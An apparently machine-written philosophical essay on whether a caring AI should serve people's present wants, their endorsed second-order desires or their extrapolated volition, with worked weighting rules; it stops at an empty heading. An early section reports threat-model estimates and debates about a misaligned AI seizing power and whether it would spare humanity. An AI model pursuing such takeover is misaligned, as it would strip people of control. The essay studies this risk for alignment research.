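# Endorsed second-order desires as a standard for AI care, between present wants and extrapolated volition

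## What it could mean for an AI to care for people on their own terms

People have desires about the world, and many also have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of that desire. Philosophers call the desire for the cigarette a first-order desire and the desire to be rid of that desire a second-order desire. Harry Frankfurt made this distinction precise in 1971. People endorse a desire when they approve of having it and repudiate it when they would rather be without it.

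An AI that cared about people and was far more capable than they were would still need a standard for what counts as helping them. One proposal is that it should further the desires people endorse, meaning those they approve of having, and treat the desires they repudiate as problems to help them with. This proposal falls between two better-known ones. The first is to serve people's present wants, meaning their current first-order desires, whether or not they endorse them. The second is to serve their extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more and thought better.

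All of these are answers to a question within AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. That goal is ambiguous, though researchers often state it as if its meaning were plain. Gabriel (2020) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that desires, intentions and values differ, and that an AI that follows one of them will sometimes act against another.

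### How much depends on the kind of care

The question matters most for an AI that nobody controls. Suppose that a misaligned AI, one that acts against its developers' intentions, gained effectively all power on Earth. If it had no motive to keep people alive, its industrial expansion would probably kill them as a by-product. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that sparing them would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. A very small motive could therefore be enough. Redwood Research guesses that some such motive is about 85 percent likely, either because the AI itself cares a little or because other powerful beings would reward it for sparing humanity. It puts the chance that the motive both exists and is sufficient at around 70 percent. These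 are rough notes on a speculative topic, and one reader who shared many of the intuitions behind them would go no higher than 10 to 15 percent for the AI caring even a little.

Keeping people alive is a low bar for care, and even that bar depends partly on what people want. Redwood Research counts as dead anyone the AI turns into an extremely different person without informed consent. It also counts anyone whose brain the AI copies into a computer without consent, unless that person would be fine with it on reflection. So even counting survivors requires deciding whether to go by what people want now or what they would want after thinking about it.

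Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, argued publicly over this in 2023. Christiano observed that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want. People kill cows to serve some other goal, but would not do it for an arbitrarily tiny gain. Christiano thought humanity would collectively spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the preferences of whatever weak agents happened to exist. Since humans are the only smart minds anyone has observed, Christiano found it odd to be confident that AI systems would have a million times less of this kindness.

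Soares replied that this kind of "kindness" is badly underdefined. There are many ways to satisfy the preferences of weak agents, and Soares expected most of them to end badly for the agents. An AI might set aside a trillionth of its resources for granting wishes, but in a way that left only the most careful and conscientious people alive and well. It might go by what people say they want, what their behaviour reveals, or the half-formed preferences of people who have thought little about the matter. Satisfying a baby's preferences might or might not include letting it grow up. Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense, and guessed that if people met a young alien species, they would sooner teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted.

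Christiano answered that ordinary helpers do not behave like this. Someone who tries to help a creature, and finds that it strongly dislikes the help, tries something else. Most people would ask the beneficiaries, learn that they do not want to be killed, and so not kill them. Respecting another's preferences usually includes respecting their autonomy and self-determination, which a helper can do without working out what they would want under ideal conditions. In his view, avoiding killing everyone does not require going as far as extrapolated volition.

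Soares had in mind a different failure, which could happen even if the creatures didn't dislike the help. Their preferences are not very consistent, and they may endorse each step yet still arrive somewhere they would have rejected had anyone extrapolated their volition at the start. Teenagers, for example, sometimes hold foolish philosophies, and with enough power some might commit to one permanently. During the exchange, Soares moved slightly towards thinking that an AI with stray preferences might keep humans around and warp them instead of killing them. But Soares still doubted that "do right by them in an intuitively reasonable way" is a simple enough target for an AI to hit by luck.

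Christiano and Soares were partly answering different questions. Christiano was asking what it takes to avoid an outcome that people would consider as bad as death. Consulting them looks sufficient for that, provided they can foresee the outcome and say no. Soares was asking what it takes for things to go well by people's own standards, and a helper who stops at every objection can still do great damage through offers that nobody refuses. Neither dwelt on the person who gives two answers when consulted. A participant in the wider discussion came close, asking why someone who cares about an alien's preferences can't also care about how the alien reflects on them, since that is just another preference, one level up.

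Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the worry in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that an AI has picked up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" and describe what it might do. It might grant any wish that anyone makes, within a small budget of energy and matter but with no safeguards, so that humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for its end. Or it might build people a small habitable world and fulfil all their apparent preferences there, including spiteful and vengeful ones and some that people would have outgrown or learned to handle. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these scenarios only as illustrations, and they expect that a real AI would never start down this path.

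The two examples fail for different reasons. In the first, one person's wish destroys everybody else, and no theory of what that person really wants would prevent this without some rule about other people. The second is closer to the present subject because many people who feel spite disapprove of feeling it, and an AI that gave their disapproval any weight would not fill a world with the results of their spite. None of the supplement's examples involves an AI that checks which wishes people are glad to have.

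In a footnote to the same text, Yudkowsky and Soares raise the possibility of pointing an AI at human preferences indirectly, without listing them. The AI would aim at whatever humans want, or at what they would want with more wisdom and knowledge. These two aims are very different, and most of the disagreement about people's "own terms" is about where between them an AI should aim. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity could in principle do something like this one day, though not with today's methods of growing AI systems by training.

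### Present wants, endorsements and extrapolated volition

Suppose Dana craves a drug and wishes that she did not. An AI that cares for her could get her the drug, keep it from her, or, if it were able, help her lose the craving. Asking Dana what she wants is not enough to decide among these, because she wants the drug and also wants to stop wanting it.

An AI that serves present wants gets her the drug. A capable one would interpret her request with some care, making sure that the dose was clean and was the one she meant, but it would not give her wish to be free of the craving any priority over the craving itself. The version of this approach that economists and AI researchers have studied most relies on revealed preferences, which an observer can infer from a person's behaviour. Gabriel grants that it has advantages, since the data are available and the AI can respond to situations for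 which nobody gave it instructions. But he also notes that many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and that people often choose things that harm them, as in addiction. He adds, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, that people who have had little learn to want little, so an AI that served their wants would help to keep them deprived.

An AI that follows endorsements considers what Dana thinks of her craving. She rejects it, so the AI does not treat her wanting the drug as a sufficient reason to supply it, and it counts her wish to be free of the craving as something she wants help with. This leaves open how far the help may go, and whether it could include refusing her the drug tonight. The approach is attractive because it relies on an attitude Dana already has, so nobody has to construct an improved Dana and ask her. If that is right, the AI has fewer choices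 of its own to make than it would under extrapolation, and it avoids the absurdity of feeding a craving that Dana wants to be rid of.

Psychology gives this reading some support as a description of people. Drawing on several disciplines, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that human preferences come in layers, from momentary urges through practical goals to long-standing commitments and abstract values. They include preferences about which motivations should govern one's actions in the layer of commitments. The layers can conflict, as Dana's do, but their existence does not show that the higher ones should take priority. Kanwal and Tran also argue that every layer changes over time and that AI systems contribute to the change, which means that an AI could end up following endorsements it helped produce.

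Extrapolated volition is the most ambitious of the three. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) introduces it with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his "decision". Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was. The friend might act on what this slightly better-informed Fred would want by handing him box B, telling him to ask for it, or letting him look inside both boxes.

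People often act on what someone else would want if they knew more, and they seldom notice doing it. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew there was no orange juice.

Yudkowsky's proposal takes the same idea much further. In its full form, a superintelligence would do what humanity would wish if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. Knowing more corrects factual errors such as Fred's. Thinking faster covers the better plan a person would find and prefer after another week on the problem. Being more the people we wished we were includes our wants about our own wants. Growing up together means that the AI models people as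 they would develop in one another's company rather than alone.

The word "coherent" refers to how the AI combines many people's extrapolated wishes, acting only where they agree. Arbital contrasts being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would still oppose after any amount of reflection, with pizza toppings, where agreement is unlikely and the AI should not interfere. For a single person such as Dana, only the extrapolation matters. Extrapolation involves what philosophers call idealization, which means replacing a person's actual attitudes with those they would have under improved conditions.

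We cannot tell what an idealized Dana would want by looking at the real one. Suppose she repudiates her craving only because she mistakenly believes that the drug is ruining her liver. A better-informed Dana might not mind the craving. In that case, an AI that followed her extrapolated volition would leave it alone, while an AI that followed her endorsements would help her get rid of it. Either AI could correct a mistake this simple by telling her about her liver, and the two approaches would then probably agree. They would still disagree if the correction required years of education or a calmer temperament than she has. Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person and their extrapolated volition "distance". When it is short, the person would readily accept their extrapolated volition once someone explained it, but when it is long, they would find it incomprehensible.

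Yudkowsky also comes closest to Christiano's ordinary helper on the question of distance. He wrote in 2004 that a human being should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling in other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky did not apply this rule to very powerful machines. In his view, a genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it on his angry orders would not have helped him. Gabriel, by contrast, has a reservation about informed preferences, because full information and sound reasoning are compatible with almost any goal, including self-destruction. An idealized Dana might therefore want the drug even more.

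Gabriel lists six things an AI might align with. They include the preferences a person's behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their objective interests, and moral values. The list has no separate entry for what people actually think of their own desires. An AI that served Dana's objective interests might look after her very well, but it would be relying on somebody else's account of what is good for her.

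AI developers already have to choose among these readings, and they sometimes combine them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, directs Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, the deeper goals behind a request, and the user's long-term wellbeing. It accepts forms of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code might not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have expressed a desire to improve their own abilities. Judging what someone "would endorse" requires at least a modest idealization, whereas an expressed desire to improve is an attitude the person already has. Many people who ask for code will never have considered whether they want to depend on a machine for it, so Claude can apply only the hypothetical test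 to them.

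## What a second-order desire is, and when it amounts to an endorsement

Dana's wish to be free of her craving clearly expresses disapproval of it. Many other wishes are harder to classify. People say they want to give something up, that they shouldn't want it, or that they would like to care about something else, but only some of these remarks express approval or disapproval of a desire they have. An AI that followed endorsements would need to identify which ones do.

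### Frankfurt's definitions

In his 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will, which he described with four terms.

A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or refrain from doing something. It has the form "A wants to X", where X is an action, but the idea extends easily to wanting objects or outcomes. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a short exposition of the article, A can want to X without feeling anything at the prospect, and even without being aware of wanting it.

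A person's *will* is the first-order desire that moves them to act. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider contrasts it with a mere want, which need not have any effect. If Dana wants both to take the drug and to stay sober, and she takes it because she craves it, her desire for the drug is her will.

A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Its simplest form is "A wants to want to X".

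A *second-order volition* is a kind of second-order desire. Someone who has one wants a certain first-order desire to be their will, meaning the one that actually moves them to act. Frankfurt thought that having second-order volitions, not just second-order desires, was essential to being a person.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt illustrated these terms with three addicts, all of whom take the drug. Someone who saw only their behaviour could not tell them apart.

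Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction. He has a first-order desire to take the drug and another to refrain. He wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, but the craving moves him anyway. Frankfurt thought such a man could meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug was not his own.

The wanton addict has the same craving and may also want to refrain, but he does not care which desire wins. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for any creature without second-order volitions, including nonhuman animals, young children and some adults. They raise a separate problem for an AI that looks for endorsements. Wantons can reason well, so this addict may plan cleverly to get his next dose and still have no view on whether his desire for it should move him. His craving is an unjudged desire, one that its owner neither endorses nor repudiates.

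The willing addict is delighted with his condition and wants his craving to move him, though it would do so even if he didn't. Frankfurt concluded that this man takes the drug freely even though his will is not free. As Scanlon explains, the desire he acts on is only by coincidence one he wants to act on. The condition he fails to meet, as Sider states it, is that if he had wanted a different desire to be his will, it would have been. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, argues that Frankfurt conflated two ideas of freedom here, the power to have a different will and the mere fact of having the will one wants.

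Endorsing a desire does not require any power over it. The willing addict endorses his craving even though his approval makes no difference to what he does, and a helper who inferred from his inability to stop that he wanted to stop would be wrong. Rostbøll argues that being satisfied with one's desires is not enough for freedom, because it also matters how the satisfaction came about. If the addict is satisfied with his craving only because the drug has made him so, that might be a reason to distrust his endorsement, but he still endorses the craving.

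Frankfurt's description of repudiated desires as an outside force can be misleading. In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014) describe an alcoholic who sincerely wants her desire to get drunk not to move her. That desire may still be central to who she is, and she could not honestly disown it. They accept that Frankfurt's account may explain which desires a person *willingly* owns. But they think a desire is characteristic of someone because it is stable in the face of experience, new information and reflection, whether or not the person likes having it. An AI that helped this woman lose her desire to drink would have her approval, but it might also change her a great deal.

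### Wanting a desire without wanting to satisfy it

Frankfurt's remaining case is a physician who treats people addicted to narcotics. He believes he would help his patients better if he knew what their craving was like, so he wants to have a real desire for the drug. But he does not want to take it, and he may take precautions so that he never does. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. He may also lack the first-order desire, because people can want a desire they don't have.

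An AI that treated his wish for a craving as a reason to give him the drug would have misunderstood him. He wants the craving for reasons to do with his work, and those reasons don't count in favor of taking the drug. Such reasons are common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, an incentive to desire something does not show that the thing is desirable. If someone offered you a prize for wanting to eat mud, you would have a reason to want the desire, but mud would be no better to eat.

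People can also want to lose a desire without thinking any less of what they desire. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, desiring happiness makes people less likely to get it. Anyone who believed this would have a good reason not to desire happiness, but could still think it worth having. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an extract from *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines someone in great pain who strongly desires not to be in that state. This person would prefer not to have the desire, because the state would not be painful if they did not dislike it. If we ignored every desire that people would rather not have, we would have to say, absurdly, that great pain cannot be bad for them.

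Frankfurt's distinction offers a way to deal with the pain case. The sufferer is in the reverse of the physician's position and would rather not have the desire for relief but, while it lasts, wants it to move them to take medicine.

| Person | Attitude to having the desire | Attitude to acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Willing addict | For | For |
| Unwilling addict | Against | Against |
| Physician | For | Against |
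| Person in great pain | Against | For |

A person's attitude to having a desire bears on whether to help them gain, keep or lose it, while their attitude to acting on it bears on whether to help them satisfy it. Someone who fully endorses a desire approves of both having it and acting on it, and someone who fully repudiates it disapproves of both. A person can approve of acting on a desire without wanting it to take priority every time. A father may be glad that he wants to paint and glad when he does, but still stop when it is time to collect his children from school.

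Philosophers disagree about what kind of attitude counts as endorsing a desire. Sayre-McCord and Smith compare Frankfurt's account with two later ones. Gary Watson thought that a higher-order desire could be arbitrary unless it reflected the person's judgement of what is worth doing. Michael Bratman proposed a policy of treating the desire as a reason when deciding how to act, which a person can have without believing that it really is one. Sayre-McCord and Smith doubt that such a policy is enough on its own. If people can follow it while believing that the desire gives them no reason, it is hard to see why it should make the desire their own. If they cannot, the policy seems to be the same as Watson's judgement. The three accounts may differ about other people, but they lead to the same conclusion about Dana, who wants her craving gone, thinks the drug not worth taking, and refuses to count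 the craving as a reason to take it.

### Lewis on valuing

David Lewis used second-order desires for a different purpose, to explain what valuing something is. He presented the idea in a symposium, Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). In the summary of the reprinted paper, Lewis (1999), *Dispositional theories of value*, he gives a schematic definition in which something of the right kind is a value exactly when we would value it under ideal conditions. This leaves open what valuing is, which things can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily.

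Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that, for Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it. A first-order desire is not enough, since an addict can desire a high without valuing it. The account is attractive partly because it connects value with motivation, since people who do not desire what they value at least want to desire it.

There is a good reason to identify valuing with second-order desires rather than third-order or higher ones. If valuing opera is desiring to desire it, then a third-order desire is only a wish to value opera, and plenty of people have that wish without valuing opera at all. This does not answer the objection that desires about desires are merely more desires, with no special authority over the rest.

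In Nolan's account of the theory, the ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, which roughly means having a full and vivid idea of what the thing desired would be like. Suppose that Tom desires to desire a monk's life but has only ever pictured the cloister garden. He values that life now, but whether it is a *value*, at least for him, depends on whether he would still desire to desire it after properly imagining the cold chapel at three in the morning and forty years with the same few companions.

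Lewis therefore uses both actual and idealized attitudes. People value things however well or poorly they imagine them, and idealization comes in only when we ask what is valuable. An AI that followed what Tom values would rely on an attitude he has, whereas one that followed what is valuable for him would have to work out how he would respond to an exercise he has never performed, which is a modest form of extrapolation. Lewis denied that his theory makes different things valuable whenever people are differently disposed, but he admitted that it comes "too close for comfort".

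"Desiring to desire" is too broad a definition of endorsement. Frankfurt's physician desires to desire the drug, so the definition, taken literally, implies that he values it, which he plainly does not. Also requiring that he want to act on the desire would exclude him.

### Attitudes that resemble endorsement

A person can act on his stronger first-order desire without endorsing it. A wanton addict may want to take the drug and also want to refrain. If the desire to refrain is stronger one day, he stays sober that day, but he has not rejected his craving, because he does not care which desire prevails.

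The word "strong" is ambiguous when applied to desires. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes behavioural desires, which dispose people to act, from genuine attractions, in which the object appeals to them. The strength of a behavioural desire depends on what the person would choose, and the strength of a genuine attraction depends on how much the object appeals. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, in which a man longs to go for a walk but receives a note from a depressed acquaintance and, with a sinking heart, visits him instead. The man's behavioural desire to visit is stronger, but the walk appeals to him much more. Neither fact determines what he thinks of his desires. He might be proud of his readiness to answer such notes, or he might see it as a weakness he would like to overcome.

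Heathwood describes a smoker who resolves to quit because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer. For a month he has intense cravings almost constantly, but throughout it he also wants not to smoke, and he acts on that want. Eventually he loses the desire to smoke and is grateful. Heathwood asks whether the man had a good month. At every moment he got what he most wanted in the behavioural sense, but he would call it a rough month that he would not care to repeat. Not smoking held no real appeal for him, as cigarettes did, and Heathwood concludes that merely behavioural wants of this kind do not contribute to well-being.

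The man's wish not to smoke is a first-order desire because it is about smoking, and he could have it without any opinion of his craving. In a variant of the case, Heathwood supposes that the man dies of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month. Had he known this would happen, he might have had no wish to abstain. Two smokers who had both said "I want to quit" a month earlier could react differently in that position. One would happily light up, which suggests that he objected to the craving only because of its consequences. The other would still hate being unable to resist cigarettes.

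A repudiation based on prudence can also be real. A smoker who wants to stop craving cigarettes because the craving will lead to cancer does have an attitude toward the craving, as Dana would if she repudiated hers because of the damage to her liver. But that attitude would probably end if the danger did.

People can believe that a desire is morally wrong and still be content to have it. Suppose Ruth wants to outshine her sister and accepts that envy is a vice, but enjoys the rivalry and has no wish to lose the desire. In a symposium with colleagues, Michael Smith uses a comparison drawn from Philippa Foot's work on morality and etiquette. Etiquette requires people to answer a third-person letter in the third person. Someone can recognise this rule without embracing it, and embracing it involves, very roughly, wanting to answer letters that way. Ruth recognises the norm against envy in much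 the same way, without embracing it.

Smith thinks that moral judgement and motivation are more closely connected than this comparison suggests. He holds that people who judge an action desirable will be motivated to do it unless they are irrational. But he grants that conditions such as despair or exhaustion can break the connection, and he quotes Michael Stocker on people who see all the good to be won but lack the will to pursue it. Watson's account would also bring endorsement closer to belief, by making it a judgement about what is worth doing. Even so, Ruth may think it worthwhile to outshine her sister while believing it is morally wrong.

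A person can have a preference about their life as a whole, as in Parfit's example of an addictive drug. He asks you to imagine that he injects you with the drug, and that every morning from now on you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if it isn't fulfilled within an hour. He gives you an ample supply. The drug has no pleasant or unpleasant effects, and the rest of your day is unchanged. You would probably not welcome this plan, and you would always regret the addiction, though much less strongly than you would want each morning's dose.

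Parfit aimed the example at "summative" theories of what is good for a person, which count each fulfilled desire as a plus and each unfulfilled one as a minus, weighted by intensity. If each morning's injection scored 10 and each day's regret scored minus 2, a year of addiction would leave you 2,920 points better off. Parfit found this implausible. He considered leaving out desires that people would prefer not to have, but rejected the idea because of the person in pain. He proposed counting only "global" preferences instead, which are about a part of one's life considered as a whole or about one's whole life. You would prefer not to become an addict and, once you were one, you would prefer to be cured. The morning cravings add nothing because you already took them into account in forming those preferences.

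The global preference and the repudiation agree here, but they are distinct, because before the injection you have no craving to repudiate, only a preference about how your life should go. In other cases they can conflict. A novelist may hate the envy that drives her to write and wish she could work without it, yet, considering her life as a whole, prefer the one with the envy and the novels to a calmer one with neither. Parfit's global theories also include preferences that people would have had if they had lived differently, whereas an endorsement is an attitude that somebody has now.

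Heathwood draws the opposite lesson from the injection. He thinks that if the addict feels compelled to take the drug but has no enthusiasm for it, satisfying the desire does him no good. But if the drug genuinely appeals to him each morning, Heathwood thinks the addiction benefits him, even if he wishes he didn't have it. Parfit's example removes the illness, expense and disruption that make real addiction bad, so Heathwood compares it to introducing someone to a food or hobby that they come to love. This follows from his view of which desires count. He includes first-order and second-order desires, local and global ones, and moral and non-moral ones, and he uses people's actual desires without idealizing them. His one restriction is that the object must genuinely appeal to the person.

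On this view, a desire still counts even if its owner repudiates it. The repudiation may count too, if its object has real appeal, but it has no priority. Heathwood is right that the word "addict" prejudices us against the example. The comparison with a hobby is less convincing, because people who come to love a hobby are usually glad they took it up, while Parfit's addict never stops regretting the injection. Heathwood is also asking what benefits a person, but a helper might respect someone's repudiation of a desire for other reasons.

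### A test for reported wishes

When somebody reports a wish such as "I want to give up cigarettes" or "I wish I cared more about my work", four questions can help to establish whether it expresses an endorsement or a repudiation:

1. Is the wish about a desire you already have, or is it about your conduct, your life as a whole, or what is right?
2. Would you rather keep that desire or be rid of it, or do you not mind?
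3. When the desire moves you to act, are you generally for that or against it?
4. What would have to change for you to answer differently?

"I wish I cared more about my work" fails at the first question if the speaker does not care about the work at all, because there is no desire yet to endorse. A person endorses an existing desire if they would keep it and approve of acting on it, and repudiates it if they would be rid of it and oppose acting on it. If they do not mind either way, the desire is unjudged. A split answer, like the physician's, calls for help with having the desire or with satisfying it, but not both. The final question shows what the attitude depends on. A smoker who answers "if cigarettes stopped causing cancer" may repudiate his craving just as sincerely as one who answers "nothing", but his repudiation depends on a fact about cigarettes that could change.

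## The standard stated as a rule an AI could follow

An AI that knows Dana repudiates her craving must still work out how much less the craving should count and how to compare it with the other things she wants. For that it needs a procedure that starts from her desires and her attitudes to them and ranks the things it could do.

### Two candidate rules

Suppose the AI can assign each of a person's desires a strength, w, on a common scale. An AI that serves present wants adds up the strengths of the desires each option would satisfy and picks the option with the highest total. An AI following the *filter rule* does the same, but leaves out every desire the person repudiates. It still counts endorsed and unjudged desires at full strength.

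Under the *weighting rule*, every desire stays in the sum but the AI adjusts its strength, so that each satisfied desire contributes

w × (1 + λe)

where e is +1 if the person endorses the desire, −1 if they repudiate it and 0 if they have not judged it. The number λ (lambda) is zero or more and sets how much these attitudes matter. If λ is 0, the AI is back to serving present wants. If λ is 0.5, an endorsed desire counts for half as much again and a repudiated one for half as much. If λ is 1, a repudiated desire counts for nothing, as under the filter rule, but endorsed desires count double. Above 1 the contribution of a repudiated desire turns negative, and the AI would treat satisfying it as a loss.

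Both rules are about satisfying desires, so when a person feels differently about having a desire than about acting on it, their attitude to acting on it should set the value of e. Otherwise the filter rule would discard a patient's desire for pain relief merely because the patient would rather not have that desire.

### Dana's case in numbers

Dana has three desires. She craves the drug with a strength of 8 and repudiates the craving. She wants to keep her job with a strength of 5 and endorses that desire. She also wants people not to interfere with her, with a strength of 4, and has never considered whether she endorses that desire. The AI can supply the drug or lock it away. If it supplies the drug, it satisfies the craving and leaves her alone, but she loses the job. If it locks the drug away, she keeps the job, but the AI interferes with her and leaves the craving unsatisfied.

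| Rule | Supply the drug | Lock it away |
|---|---|---|
| Present wants | 8 + 4 = 12 | 5 |
| Filter rule | 4 | 5 |
| Weighting rule, λ = 0.25 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6.25 |
| Weighting rule, λ = 0.5 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 7.5 |
| Weighting rule, λ = 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 10 |

If the AI goes by Dana's present wants, supplying the drug wins by a wide margin. Under the filter rule, which leaves her craving out of the sum, locking the drug away wins by a single point. If her desire to be left alone had a strength of 6, supplying would win even under the filter rule, because of a desire she has never judged.

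Under the weighting rule, the answer depends on λ. Supplying the drug scores 8(1 − λ) + 4, which is 12 − 8λ. Locking it away scores 5(1 + λ), which is 5 + 5λ. The two are equal when 13λ = 7, or when λ is about 0.54. The AI gives Dana the drug if λ is below that value and locks it away if λ is above it.

Dana never supplied this number. She wants the drug and hates wanting it, but neither attitude determines whether her hatred should reduce the craving's weight by 50 percent or 60. The AI or its developers have to choose. Designers of recommender systems, the algorithms that select what people see on digital platforms, already make choices like this. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified formula for ranking posts. The probability that a user will share a post counts ten times as much as the probability that they will like it, and the probability that the post is clickbait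 counts against it with the same tenfold weight. Users who share a post have not said that a share should count for ten likes. Brown argues that such systems frustrate people's second-order desires because the behaviour they track reveals little about what people endorse. The weighting rule would add those desires to the formula, but users still would not have set their weight.

Perhaps Dana could set it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, 2026) presents a method for expressing in ordinary language what a model has inferred about someone's preferences, so that people can edit it. In head-to-head comparisons, participants preferred the profiles this method produced and judged its predictions more accurate. An AI might tell Dana, "I am counting your craving at half its strength because you dislike it," and ask whether that is right. Her answer would be better than a guess, but it would be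 a new attitude, formed in reply to a question she had probably never considered. She might also give a different figure during a craving than she would the next morning.

The rule is also crude because it allows e only three values. Dana might repudiate her craving only mildly, and an AI that scored her attitude at −0.5 instead of −1 would keep supplying the drug until λ reached about 0.78. Measuring her attitude more carefully would therefore change the value of λ at which the AI stops, but λ itself would still not come from her.

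### Armstrong's scheme for combining preferences

The fullest existing scheme of this kind is a research agenda that Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, published in June 2019. It aims to combine one person's preferences at a given time into a single utility function, which assigns every possible outcome a score for an AI to maximise. Armstrong calls the inputs partial preferences. Each compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor, and is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. The AI would identify these preferences from the person's actual or predicted answers to short hypothetical questions that do not put them in an unusual state of mind. It would then group similar preferences, extend them to situations the person has not considered, and add them up by weight. Extending them is a hard problem in itself. Armstrong later studied how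 an AI can extend its concepts to unfamiliar situations, which he discusses in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

Endorsement enters through meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous), which raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the AI sorts preferences by level and combines them from the top down, revising its method as it finishes each level. A higher-level preference does not automatically override a lower-level one. For example, someone's vague wish to conform to a formal standard of behaviour need not override their strong love for a particular person. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which Armstrong co-wrote, makes the same point about weak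 meta-preferences and strong first-order preferences. The filter rule violates this condition because even a faint repudiation deletes a desire, however strong.

An earlier version, Armstrong's *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), is closer to the weighting rule. The AI gives each value a person might hold a weight from 0 to 100, and a number from −1 to 1 for how far that value endorses or opposes a goal or another value. Armstrong's example is a person who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. The AI can tell that both values have some weight because the person sometimes gives in, feels ashamed afterwards, and takes precautions against eating bacon. The person might also hold the value "I'm not worried about my weight". This opposes the goal of being slim but isn't a wish to be fat, so Armstrong lets it reduce the weight of slimness to zero and no further. If wanting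 to be slim had a weight of 60 and not worrying about it had a weight of 80, slimness would end up with a weight of zero.

The same reasoning suggests that λ should be no higher than 1. Above that, the weighting rule would treat Dana's wish to be free of her craving as a wish for every dose to be withheld from her, which is a different wish. She may have both, but the AI would need evidence of the second.

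In *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), Armstrong applied the later scheme to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot has muddled preferences about where the objects should go, with weights of up to 20, including two minor ones about a conveyor belt, with weights of 2 and 1. It also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 2, that only preferences involving the bins should matter. This takes 2 off each conveyor-belt preference, and since no weight can fall below zero, both disappear. Another meta-preference, with a weight of 1, is that the robot should care about eggs and cubes in the same way. It moves each of the main preferences one point towards equality, but a weight of 1.5 would have been needed to make them equal.

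The weighting rule multiplies desires, whereas this method adds to them or subtracts from them. It would reduce Dana's craving from 8 by the strength of her repudiation and increase her desire to keep her job from 5 by the strength of her endorsement. The AI would lock the drug away if those two strengths came to more than 7. This method has no λ, and a half-hearted repudiation would reduce the craving less than a fierce one, which seems right. But the AI now has to measure how much Dana hates her craving on the same scale as the craving itself, and nothing about her determines how to convert one into the other. She also hasn't said whether her attitudes should subtract from her desires or multiply them. The difference can be large, because multiplication takes more from a strong craving than from a weak one, while subtraction takes the same amount from both.

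Armstrong openly acknowledges such choices. The scheme lets people have preferences about how their preferences are combined. In the toy model, the robot might want the AI to give less weight to any preference that varies with how a question is phrased. The AI then blends the result with the standard method's, using a default weight for the standard method that the robot's preferences do not supply. Armstrong also accepts that designers may have to override people's views about the process with their own judgement, since most people have not thought much about it. The 2018 text's standard is "adequacy" rather than elegance. The result must not be disastrous by the person's current values, and any strong value must strongly influence it unless the person's other values strongly oppose that value. Armstrong hopes that the arbitrary choices will not matter much if the scheme meets this standard.

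This is a reasonable hope for disasters. Dana has strong and varied preferences against being killed or permanently isolated, and almost any way of combining them would lead an AI to avoid both. It is less reassuring about whether she gets the drug tonight, because that may depend on whether someone set λ to 0.5 or 0.6.

The scheme also departs in places from people's actual attitudes, because it uses predicted answers to questions nobody has asked and corrects for some false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI serves their wish for happiness and respect and steers them away from the match. The scheme does not correct people's character, so a selfish person gets a selfish utility function. In the discussion of Armstrong's *A theory of human values*, one critic objected that letting each person's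 meta-preferences determine their final preferences could lock in people's values before anyone had worked out how to reason well about such things. Armstrong's scheme takes a person at one moment, partly so that the AI cannot gain by influencing what it is supposed to measure, whereas Kanwal and Tran aim to steer how people's preferences change as they interact with AI systems.

### What a repudiation licenses

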